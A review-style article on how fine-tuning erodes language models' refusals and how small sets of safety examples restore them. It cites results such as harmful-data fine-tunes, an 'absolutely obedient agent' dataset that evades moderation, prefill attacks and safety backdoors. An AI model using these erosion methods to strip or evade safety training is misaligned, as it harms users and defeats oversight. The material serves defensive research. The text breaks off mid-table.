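# Restoring the safety of fine-tuned language models with little data, across model sizes

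## How safety training wears off, and what counts as restoring it

A large language model is first pretrained to predict text, which teaches it to continue documents of every kind. At this stage, it will usually continue a request for burglary instructions with burglary instructions. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. This usually combines imitation of written answers with preference-based methods, which push the model towards the answers that people rate higher. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of Google's Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 85.4% of them, and the safety-trained version to 2.1%.

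Further training can undo much of a model's safety training. Safety erosion is the loss of refusals when somebody trains a finished model on new data, and it can happen even when the new data are harmless. Restoration, also called re-alignment, recovery or patching, is any procedure that brings the refusals back.

### What fine-tuning does to a model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, usually to suit it to one job or style. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. For closed models, companies such as OpenAI sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the company trains and hosts the resulting model.

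Each example pairs a request with the answer the customer wants. Training looks for a change Δθ to the model's weights θ that makes those answers more probable. For m examples with requests uᵢ and answers aᵢ, it minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ), summed over i = 1, …, m.

The sum has no term for refusals unless the dataset contains some. If a weight change helps with the customer's examples but also makes the model more likely to explain how to commit burglary, the objective does not penalize that second effect.

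Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. LoRA is commonly used because it needs less memory. It also confines the change to a few directions.

### Three kinds of data that erode refusals

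Training on openly harmful data removes a model's safety training fastest. In the classic demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, for less than $0.20 in fees. The share of test requests that received answers rated most harmful rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had generalized beyond the examples. In the later paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the same Llama model on a hundred harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

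A provider's filters can miss training data that weakens a model's safety. The 2023 study also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent". None of the moderation tools in the study flagged any of the examples, yet after ten passes over them the model gave harmful answers to 87.3% of the test requests.

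Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the data are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers. Full fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%, while LoRA on the same number of examples lowered it to 2.4%.

The second figure does not hold for LoRA in general, which seems to slow the erosion rather than prevent it. At 5,000 Alpaca examples, the LoRA version of the same model reached 44.8%. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA on 1,600 Alpaca examples and saw this Llama model go from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, depending on the random seed. Full fine-tuning took it to between 74% and 83%. Their LoRA runs made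 200 weight updates, while Guo and colleagues' run on 100 examples made about 20.

The 75.4% came from a rough fine-tune, which also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0. Gentler settings do less harm. In the 2023 study, one pass over Alpaca at Meta's recommended learning rate and batch size took Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%, and Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made matters worse. *DataRx* (2026) reports that, for three newer models, a tenfold increase in learning rate greatly enlarged the safety loss on most tasks, though it also tended to improve accuracy on the task. A customer who tunes for accuracy may therefore move towards the damaging settings without noticing.

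The content of the harmless data also affects how much safety a model loses. Across seven chat models, Cao and colleagues found that general instruction data raised harmful compliance by at least ten points in 54 of 63 LoRA runs. Training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged. The Llama model that lost so many refusals after training on Alpaca had a harmful compliance rate of only 0.3% after the mathematics problems. One exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose refusal rate fell by 23 to 35 points on the same mathematics data.

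The third source is data that are bad in one narrow way, such as programming answers with security holes, but contain no dangerous requests. Training on such data can make a model behave badly across many unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues credit the finding for insecure code to Betley and colleagues (2025). The loss of refusals may be only part of the damage, so a test made up of harmful requests can miss some of it.

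### Measuring what was lost

Most of the percentages above are versions of the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. A lower ASR means a safer model. The tester gives the model every request in a test set, and a judge labels each answer as safe or unsafe. The name comes from research on attacks, but in work on erosion there is often no attack, and the tester simply asks.

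The judge is nearly always software, and judges differ a lot. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) searches the answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. The 2023 study had GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s. Cao and colleagues asked a language model to choose among refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherent text. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) checked four automated judges against human labels on 596 answers. One, a purpose-built classifier, caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. The other three, all general chat models, caught between 6% and 65%. The ASR from one judge could therefore be roughly ten times the ASR from another on the same answers.

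The choice of test set can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics and tested it on several collections of harmful prompts. The fine-tuned model was safer than the original on one collection and less safe on another. Sampling settings also add noise to the results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, list safety benchmarks that use temperatures (the setting for randomness in a model's answers) from 0.01 to 1.0. An ASR of 10% in one paper and 20% in another may therefore describe equally safe models. Comparisons within one study that uses the same judge and test set throughout are much more reliable.

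A model can also get a low ASR by becoming useless, since one that refuses every request scores zero. Two other measures guard against this. Utility is performance on the customer's task and on general benchmarks such as MMLU. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts written to look unsafe. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee et al., 2026) describes one repair that would look excellent by ASR alone because it raised refusals of harmful requests to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of the harmless ones.

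### Remedies, and how to score them

Surveys sort the remedies by when they are applied. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hardening the model before the customer's fine-tuning, changing the fine-tuning itself, and repairing the model afterwards. A slightly different division is more useful for restoration with little data.

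Prevention happens during fine-tuning. The provider mixes safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals or other safe answers) into the customer's data, or limits how far the weights can move. This doesn't strictly restore safety, because the model never stops refusing, but it uses the same examples as repair, so the two can be compared by how much data they need.

Repair with data takes a model whose safety has eroded and trains it briefly on safety examples alone. Huang and colleagues say providers have had reason to avoid this because repeating safety training for every customer takes too much computing and may reduce the model's performance on the customer's task. Both objections assume large safety datasets, so they are much weaker if a few dozen examples are enough, as Guo and colleagues' repairs suggest.

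Repairing a model by editing its weights takes little or no training. These methods compute a correction and apply it directly to the eroded model, often using the safe checkpoint from before the erosion as a reference model. A provider has that checkpoint, but someone who downloaded only the eroded model may not be able to use methods that need it.

To compare repairs that start from different amounts of damage, it helps to ask what fraction of the damage each one undid:

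recovered share = (eroded ASR − restored ASR) / (eroded ASR − original ASR).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts at 5%, rises to 65% as its safety erodes, and falls to 20% after repair. The repair reversed 45 of the 60 points, so the recovered share is 75%. A return to 5% would be 100% recovery. A repair that reached 2% would score 105%, because the model would be safer on this test than when it started.

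The recovered share can be accurate even if the judge makes many mistakes, provided its error rates are the same on all three versions of the model. Suppose the judge flags a fraction t of the truly harmful answers and a fraction f of the harmless ones. A true rate a is then measured, on average, as f + (t − f)a. Every difference between two measured rates shrinks by the same factor, t − f, which cancels in the division. With t = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the invented model would appear to go from about 8% to 41% and back to 16%, and its recovered share would still be 75%.

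That condition often fails. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case in which two systems have the same true attack success rate, but the judge's error rates differ between them, so the expected ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. Models whose safety has eroded are prone to this problem because fine-tuning can damage their prose as well as their refusals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained small models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then answered safety questions with little more than a single character, which the judge, Meta's Llama Guard, often labelled unsafe. A repair that only taught such a model to write sentences again could produce a high recovered share without restoring any refusals. Judging gets harder even when the text stays readable. The two judges that Cao and colleagues used agreed on 98.7% of answers after LoRA but on 93.3%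 after full fine-tuning.

The ratio is unstable when the loss is small. If a model erodes from 5% to 8%, a repair that brings it back to 6% recovers 67% of the loss by moving two points. That change is smaller than the median difference of five points between Cao and colleagues' repeated runs, which were identical except for the random seed.

Full recovery only returns a model to its starting rate, which can be poor, or look fine on one test and poor on another. The unmodified instruct models in Guo and colleagues' study answered only 6% to 7% of requests harmfully on HEx-PHI, the 330-request set behind their main results. On StrongREJECT, an unmodified instruct model gave safe answers just 44.8% of the time. A repair with a recovered share of 100% on StrongREJECT would leave a model that still answers more than half of the harmful requests. The restored ASR itself is therefore the relevant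 number for deciding whether to release a model. The data a repair needs is better measured by examples to target, the number of safety examples it takes to bring a stated failure rate below a stated level.

The number of safety examples needed to restore a model may depend on its size. A larger model might need fewer, because it learns more from each example or because more of its original training survives fine-tuning. It could just as well need more, if there is more behaviour to correct. Most restoration experiments use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether larger models need less data.

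The other open question is whether restored refusals are as robust as the ones they replace. Two models can have the same ASR on plainly worded requests but very different ASRs when someone disguises the request, writes the first words of the answer for the model, or fine-tunes it again. An attacker may also have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger phrase activates it. Even the original model may not resist all of these attacks. When Qi, Panda and colleagues supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, safety-trained models went from almost no harmful completions to more than 50%. It is therefore fair to judge a repair by whether the restored model withstands the attacks that the original withstood.

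## Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data

The simplest way to prevent safety erosion is to include some refusals in the fine-tuning data. Of N training examples, a share r are safety examples and the rest come from the customer. With N = 10,000 and r = 0.1, the provider trains the model on 1,000 safety examples and 9,000 task examples in random order. If each weight update uses 16 examples, an average of 1.6 are safety examples, and about four in five updates include at least one.

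Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, write the resulting objective as

task loss + λ × safety loss, with λ = r / (1 − r).

At r = 0.1, λ is 0.11, so the refusals have only a ninth of the task's weight. That can be enough because the model already refuses harmful requests, and the safety examples only have to preserve that behavior. If the model gives the next word of a training answer a probability p, training raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − p. When the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.99, 1 − p is 0.01, and the safety examples barely disturb the task training. If task training lowers that probability to 0.10, 1 − p rises to 0.90, and the correction becomes ninety times as strong. Harmless task data contain no harmful requests, so they don't oppose this correction directly. If the customer's data include harmful answers, the two kinds of example conflict, and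 a small share of refusals may not be enough.

### Early results

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Meta's original LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and on Falcon-7B, none of which had safety training. It added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions, so the safety share r ranged from 0.5% to 9%. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe answers. Harmfulness fell with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. General ability hardly changed. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA-7B scored 77.1 on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, compared with 77.2 with none.

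The same model gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The dataset that made the model safe also made it much less useful on harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

For erosion, the more important question is whether mixing protects refusals that a model already has. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and mixed in 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. Training made six passes through the mathematics problems and one through the safety examples, so refusals made up roughly 5% of the examples processed.

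They then tested two kinds of harmful request. DirectHarm4 has 400 short, direct demands, much like the safety examples. GSM-Danger has 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end with a harmful demand. The table gives the ASR in percent for three templates, meaning the fixed text wrapped around every request. Each model used the same template in training and testing. The last column uses the formula for the recovered share, but for damage prevented rather than repaired.

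| Template | Test | Original | Mathematics only | With safety examples | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | DirectHarm4 | 2.75 | 11.00 | 0.25 | 130% |
| Plain chat | GSM-Danger | 4 | 22 | 14 | 44% |
| Alpaca format | DirectHarm4 | 4.75 | 46.42 | 1.25 | 108% |
| Alpaca format | GSM-Danger | 4 | 41 | 13 | 76% |
| Safety prompt | DirectHarm4 | 0.75 | 15.75 | 2.50 | 88% |
| Safety prompt | GSM-Danger | 0 | 38 | 12 | 68% |

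Mixing in safety examples only partly protected the model against requests that looked unlike those examples. The mixed model was about as safe as the original, or safer, on direct demands, but it still gave harmful answers to disguised ones 12% to 14% of the time. The exact gap between the two is uncertain because the results with safety data come from single runs and every GSM-Danger request ends with the same demand, for a social media post encouraging dangerous behaviour.

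Changing the template lowered the attack success rate on disguised requests more than adding safety data did. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned with the plain template and added the safety prompt only at test time, the rate on the disguised requests in GSM-Danger was 5% without any safety examples and 4% with all 2,483.

### Why more safety data can make a model less safe

A provider rarely has the data from a model's original safety training, because even developers who release their weights seldom publish it. The provider can use a public safety dataset instead, but some of these make the model less safe. *DataRx* fine-tuned three models on seven tasks with one safety example for every hundred task examples, or about 70 to 100 safety examples per run. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average ASR of 20.2% after fine-tuning on task data alone. Adding random examples from the public dataset Aegis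 lowered this to 7.5%, while adding the same number from BeaverTails, another public dataset, raised it to 59.2%.

Some of the BeaverTails answers are not safe. One request is for a way to slip an insect into someone's food. Llama refused, but the answer in the dataset gave advice. Training on that pair teaches the model to comply where it used to refuse. Fang and colleagues saw the same effect at r = 0.1, where BeaverTails raised the average rate of harmful answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 6.3% to 31.6%.

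DataRx tries to pick out the examples that would correct the model most. It first runs the model on 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers and averages the internal activations of each group at every layer. The refusal score R of any answer is its similarity to the average refusal minus its similarity to the average harmful answer, averaged over the layers. Each candidate then gets the value

R(answer in the dataset) − R(model's own answer),

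and the method keeps the candidates with the highest values. A request to deface Mount Rushmore ranked near the top. The dataset's refusal scored 0.140 and the model's chatty reply −0.100, a gap of 0.240. The insect example scored −0.271.

With examples chosen this way from BeaverTails, Llama's ASR was 13.7% instead of 59.2%. Most of that improvement probably came from removing bad answers rather than from the ranking, because DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests, while the random sample had no such filter. A simpler method that samples refusals evenly across types of harm reached 27.9%. With the cleaner Aegis data, the simpler method gave 6.0% and DataRx 4.3%, so careful ranking adds little when the source is already good. Neither method was enough for Mistral-7B, whose original safety training was weak. Its ASR was 78.8% after task training and 30.0% with DataRx's Aegis examples.

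GR-SAP has the model write its own safety data instead of using public data. The model generates requests on safety topics and answers them, and software removes odd, repeated and irrelevant requests. A separate safety classifier then flags the model's unsafe answers, usually fewer than one in ten, and GR-SAP replaces them with safe ones. Half the safety examples in the final mix come from these corrected cases, if there are enough.

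At r = 0.1, averaged over five tasks, this lowered the rate of harmful answers for all four models that Fang and colleagues tested:

| Model | Task data only | With GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.28% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.41% | 10.70% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.54% | 13.68% |

OLMo-2 is the only model in the group with published safety data, and mixing in those original examples gave 0.60%, about the same as mixing in the generated ones. Task accuracy mostly changed by less than a point. Mistral was the exception, losing nine points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and four on medical questions.

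Correcting the model's answers produced nearly all of the benefit on Llama. With the raw answers, the harmful rate was 5.9%, hardly better than the 6.3% without any safety data. Deleting the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 5.0%, and correcting them lowered it to 0.6%. Examples the model already handles well seem to add little, which is also the idea behind DataRx.

Fang and colleagues then varied r from 0 to 0.3 on OLMo-2 and Llama. In most cases, the harmful rate fell until about r = 0.1 and rose after that. For example, after GSM8K training without safety examples, Llama answered about 23% of requests harmfully on WildJailbreak, a test that includes disguised requests. The rate was 0.86% at r = 0.1 and 8.07% at r = 0.3.

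They suggest that adding a lot of data introduces noise that makes the model worse at distinguishing what to refuse. Another possible cause is that the corrected cases, which are a small part of the generated set, run out, so a larger r may add mostly easy examples. *DataRx* reports a similar reversal with Aegis on GSM8K, where a few examples lowered the ASR sharply and further ones sometimes raised it. The ASR rose as the share of randomly chosen BeaverTails examples grew.

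### Over-refusal

Too many safety examples, even clean ones, can make a model refuse harmless requests. In *DataRx*, the mixes that produced safer models generally also produced more refusals on XSTest. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that additional safety examples brought smaller and smaller safety gains while over-refusal kept rising.

The share of general data in the mix may matter more than the number of refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) greatly increased the number of refusals in a safety dataset for a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1 billion parameters, without adding general data. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. The paper then varied only that share. The model refused every harmful test request with up to 30% general data and between 88% and 94% of them with more, but each test had only 16 requests,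 so the drop amounts to one or two answers. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found a clearer trade-off when it combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones. More general data preserved more of the model's abilities but weakened the safety gain.

A more targeted remedy is to add harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters first on safety examples alone, then again with an equal number of harmless prompts that were worded like attacks. Refusals of such harmless prompts fell from 74–84% to 30–51% in the larger model and from 90–94% to 52–72% in the smaller one, but the ASR on WildJailbreak rose by two to six points. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also chose equal numbers, 1,200 of each kind.

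The wording of the safe answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared answers that contain a refusal statement with answers that only give reasons for not helping. Training on reasons alone caused fewer false refusals at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

### Getting more from each safety example

Two methods from 2024 address a harder case, in which the customer's data contain harmful answers. The first is BackdoorAlign, from *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), in which the provider plants a backdoor that makes the model safer. The provider puts a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of each safety example, and the model learns to associate that string with refusing harmful requests. After training, the provider silently adds the string to every user's request.

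Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples alone raised its attack success rate from 3.3% to 94.9%. Adding 11 ordinary safety examples to the training data reduced the rate to 34.9%, and adding the same 11 examples with a secret string reduced it to 3.6%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 5.5% before the attack, 60.0% with ordinary safety examples, and 14.9% with safety examples that included the string.

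The defence only slightly reduced performance on useful tasks. When the customer's data also contained 1,000 examples of a real task, the defence lowered the score for summarizing dialogues from 0.48 to 0.46 and the score for writing database queries from 0.95 to 0.91. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 13 points on a science test with the defence, but it lost about as many without it, so the harmful data caused the drop. The defence also makes every request 150 tokens longer.

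The larger drawback is that the safety depends on the string. Without it, the Llama model's ASR was 26.2%. BackdoorAlign therefore suits a company that hosts the model and controls its input, but it gives much weaker protection once somebody else has the weights.

Lisa, the second method, separates the two kinds of data in time. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between 100 updates on safety data and 900 on the customer's data. Alternation alone did little. When a tenth of 5,000 customer examples were harmful, it lowered the rate of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B from 51.6% to 49.0%, apparently because the weights moved too far during the long stretches of task training. Lisa therefore adds a penalty to the loss in each stretch,

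(ρ/2) ‖w − w₀‖²,

where w are the current weights, w₀ are the weights at the last switch and ρ sets the strength. This brought the rate down to 40.2%, while ordinary mixing gave 43.9%. Training on safety data alone left it at 34.0%, so Lisa prevented about two-thirds of the avoidable damage.

The effect on utility depended on the task. Accuracy in classifying film review sentiment fell by about half a percentage point on average. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 6.6% to 2.4% for OPT-2.7B, but rose from 24.3% to 28.0% for Mistral-7B. Training took 8% longer and used about 3 GB more memory.

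Most of the safety seems to come from the penalty. Without any safety data, the penalty gave a lower average rate of harmful answers than the full method (32.5% against 39.6%), but accuracy on the reviews dropped from 94.8% to 87.0%. The safety data in Lisa may mainly help by letting the model move far enough to learn the task.

### What sets the amount needed

The quality of the safety examples matters most, since a hundred bad ones can be worse than none. The range of harms they cover matters next. Wang and colleagues compared different ways to choose their eleven examples. Taking one from each of eleven categories of harm gave an ASR of 3.6%, choosing at random gave 7.6%, and using examples written by a language model gave 20.7%. The test used the same eleven categories, so eleven examples might work less well against other kinds of harm. The range of phrasings in the examples matters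 too. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse such instructions.

The evidence that safety examples should resemble the customer's task is weaker. The GSM-Danger results suggest that they should, since the requests that got through were those that looked like the mathematics data. *DataRx* also tested a method that rewrites safety examples in the style of the task. With Aegis as the source, this lowered the ASR from 7.5% to 6.1% for Llama, from 13.8% to 9.6% for Qwen and from 37.8% to 30.1% for Mistral. The gains were much larger with BeaverTails, but the rewriting may also have cleaned up harmful answers in that dataset. When each model instead rewrote the Aegis answers in its own words, all three ended up less safe than with the original answers.

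These differences make it impossible to name one number of examples that works everywhere, and the studies cover a narrow range of sizes.

| Study | Models | Safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | LLaMA 7B and 13B, Falcon 7B | 100 to 2,000 examples (0.5% to 9%) |
| Lyu and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | 2,483 examples (about 5%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo (size not public) | 11 examples (10% in the main test) |
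| Huang and colleagues | OPT 2.7B, Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B | 100 of every 1,000 updates |
| Fang and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | 10% |
| *DataRx* | Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | about 1% |

Only the two LLaMA models allow a comparison of sizes within one family, and both became safer in a similar way as the number of safety examples grew. Bianchi and colleagues did not work out how many examples each model needed to reach a given level of safety, and they say they do not know whether that number stays the same for larger models.

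## Restoring refusals with a few safety examples after fine-tuning

Repairing a model after fine-tuning has one advantage over mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data, since no task examples counteract the safety training. But the model also has no task examples to maintain its performance on the customer's task, so the repair has to be brief. Published repairs of this kind need little data, and the smallest uses a single safety example.

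### Repair with one example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, began with 256 harmful requests from eleven categories of harm and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal for each. They then used a two-level optimization to find the most useful pair. The inner level trains the eroded model on the selected examples. The outer level searches for the selection that minimises

D(original ‖ repaired) on harmful requests + D(fine-tuned ‖ repaired) on task requests + λ‖w‖².

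D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities for possible answers differ. A good selection therefore produces a model that responds to harmful requests like the original model and handles the customer's task like the fine-tuned model. The vector w has a 1 for each selected example and a 0 for each of the others. If the search must pick a set number of examples, ‖w‖² is the same for every selection, so the last term only matters while the solver is using fractional weights.

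The search selected a request for ways to bypass system security checks. The answer, in two short sentences, declines to help and tells the user to follow security guidelines. Zhang and colleagues trained each model whose safety had eroded on this pair for ten epochs, or passes through the data, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. With only one example, this amounts to ten weight updates.

They measured the ASR on the 330 requests of HEx-PHI, using a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to judge the answers. GPT-4 also graded answers to 520 requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither test set overlaps with the 256 candidates. The table gives the ASR in percent for three models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples.

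| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 110% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 | 102% |

Mistral's share is (98.5 − 16.4) / (98.5 − 23.6) = 82.1 / 74.9, or 110%. This figure makes the repaired model seem safer than it is, because the original Mistral had weak safety training. The repaired model still gave harmful answers to about 54 of the 330 requests. Llama's result is much stronger, with no harmful answers to the 330 requests, although its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.9%.

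The repair also worked after fine-tuning for ordinary tasks. Training on dialogue summaries raised the ASR to 30.9% for Llama, 45.2% for Mistral and 33.9% for Qwen, and the same single example lowered it to 0.0%, 18.5% and 10.3%. Across summaries, school mathematics and database queries, with or without 100 harmful examples in the data, no model lost more than 0.3 points on its task. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the repair took 0.02 GPU-hours, or a little over a minute. STAR-DSS, which adjusts the training signal token by token during fine-tuning, was the only other method compared that reached an ASR of zero, and it added 2.45 hours.

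### Varying the damage and the example

More harmful data did not make the repair harder. After 1,000 harmful examples, the three models had ASRs of 99.4% to 100%, and one safety example lowered them to 0.0%, 17.0% and 10.6%. The results after 500 harmful examples were almost the same. This is a weaker test than it looks because 100 harmful examples had already removed nearly all refusals, so the ASR had little room to rise.

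Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who anticipates the repair. They added the question used in the repair to the harmful data and paired it with advice on how to get past the checks. After repair, the models scored within 0.3 points of their earlier results. The single repair example also lowered the attack success rate on models with a backdoor.

The choice of example mattered more. On a Llama-2-7B-Chat with an ASR of 95.2%, each of three general refusals, including the selected one, brought the rate to between 0.0% and 0.3%. Refusals on specific topics were less reliable. The resulting ASR was 0.6% for a refusal about illegal activity, 3.0% for fraud, 12.4% for economic harm and 16.4% for malware, with an average of 7.4% over the eleven topics. Almost any refusal still restored most of the lost safety. The model's ASR was 0.0% before fine-tuning, so even the malware example reversed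 83% of the increase.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that general safety data is better than topic-specific data. The evidence is thin, because each topic has only one example. Bypassing security checks is also a topic, and is closely related to malware, yet the examples for these two topics gave the best and the worst results.

They then repaired three models with increasing numbers of safety examples. Examples beyond the first hardly improved the ASR, while accuracy on database queries began to fall noticeably, and they recommend using only one. However, training for ten epochs on more examples also means more weight updates, unless the batch size grows too. The drop in accuracy may come from the longer training rather than the additional examples, in which case a provider could use a more varied set and stop earlier.

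### How much data the repair used

*Safety at One Shot* states in its abstract that one example is enough to recover safety fully. The final training run uses one example, but the search for that example used 256 candidate pairs, the customer's task data and a set of harmful requests, with the original model as a reference. The 0.02 GPU-hours seem to exclude this search. Training on each of the 256 candidates in turn would take about five GPU-hours at that rate, plus the time to test each result.

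The objection is much weaker now that the example is public. Zhang and colleagues used the same example for all three models in the table and after every kind of fine-tuning, so a provider can copy it without repeating the search. The two other general refusals did about as well on Llama-2, which suggests a sensible guess might have been enough.

The GPT-4.1 repair used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not accept fewer. These examples lowered the ASR from 96.4% to 0.0% after harmful fine-tuning and from 12.4% to 0.0% after training on database queries. This is good evidence that a little data can repair a commercial model, but it doesn't show that one example would be enough.

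A bigger gap in the evidence is that Zhang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal with XSTest or a similar test. All three open models in the table ended up with a lower ASR than they started with, and Mistral's fell by 7.2 points. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the repair made the models better at recognising harmful requests or made them refuse more of everything that sounds risky.

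The other measurements show that the repaired model doesn't refuse everything. Llama-2's MMLU score was 45.78 before the repair and 45.76 after it, and its score on MT-bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, also barely changed. But database queries, school mathematics and exam questions rarely sound dangerous, so a model could do well on them and still refuse harmless requests that do, such as how to kill a computer process.

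Several details suggest that over-refusal deserves a proper test. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied the correction directly to the weights and varied its strength. The ASR stayed fairly high at strengths below 0.8, while above 1.2 the model began to refuse harmless requests and its task score dropped quickly. They recommend a strength between 1.0 and 1.2, which leaves little margin. Repair by training has no strength setting, but its learning rate and number of epochs play a similar role.

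The repaired model also seems to copy its one training example. When asked about making a pipe bomb, the original Llama-3.1 refused and explained that explosives are illegal and dangerous. The repaired model refused in two short sentences and told the user to follow safety guidelines, which is nearly the wording of the training example. The repair data is also highly repetitive, since it consists of one refusal repeated ten times. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that training on repetitive sets of standard refusals often makes models decline harmless requests.

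An example from another dataset makes the same worry more concrete. Zhang and colleagues searched 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data. In the best pair they found, the user asks the model to say something bad, and the model answers that it doesn't understand the question. Training on this pair brought ASR down to 0.0% for Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1, 11.7% for Qwen and 19.6% for Mistral. But the answer isn't a refusal, and a model that learned to say it was confused would score just as well. They report no measure of usefulness for this variant.

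### Ten and fifty examples after harmless fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues repaired models with a few safety examples and don't describe searching for the best ones. Ten examples brought the ASR to 0% for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. They list a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and five epochs in batches of eight, which comes to about ten weight updates for ten examples and 35 for 50. The ten-example repair therefore took about as many updates as the one-example repair, at half the learning rate.

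Both numbers are upper limits on how many examples to aim for, since Guo and colleagues don't report smaller sets that failed. The ASR is also a poor guide to how much repair a model might need. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, the ordinary Llama instruct model had an ASR of 71.2%, slightly below its 75.4% after 100. The longer training did no more harm by this measure, but the model's MMLU score shows that it moved much further from its starting point in other respects.

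The next table covers versions of the two models with extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, which gave them an ASR of 0%. Guo and colleagues then damaged the safety of these versions by fully fine-tuning them on 5,000 Alpaca examples, and repaired it with 50 safety examples.

| Model | Extra safety examples | MMLU: original | MMLU: eroded | MMLU: repaired | BoolQ: eroded | BoolQ: repaired |
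|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 66.5 | 30.6 | 32.7 | 64.6 | 68.1 |
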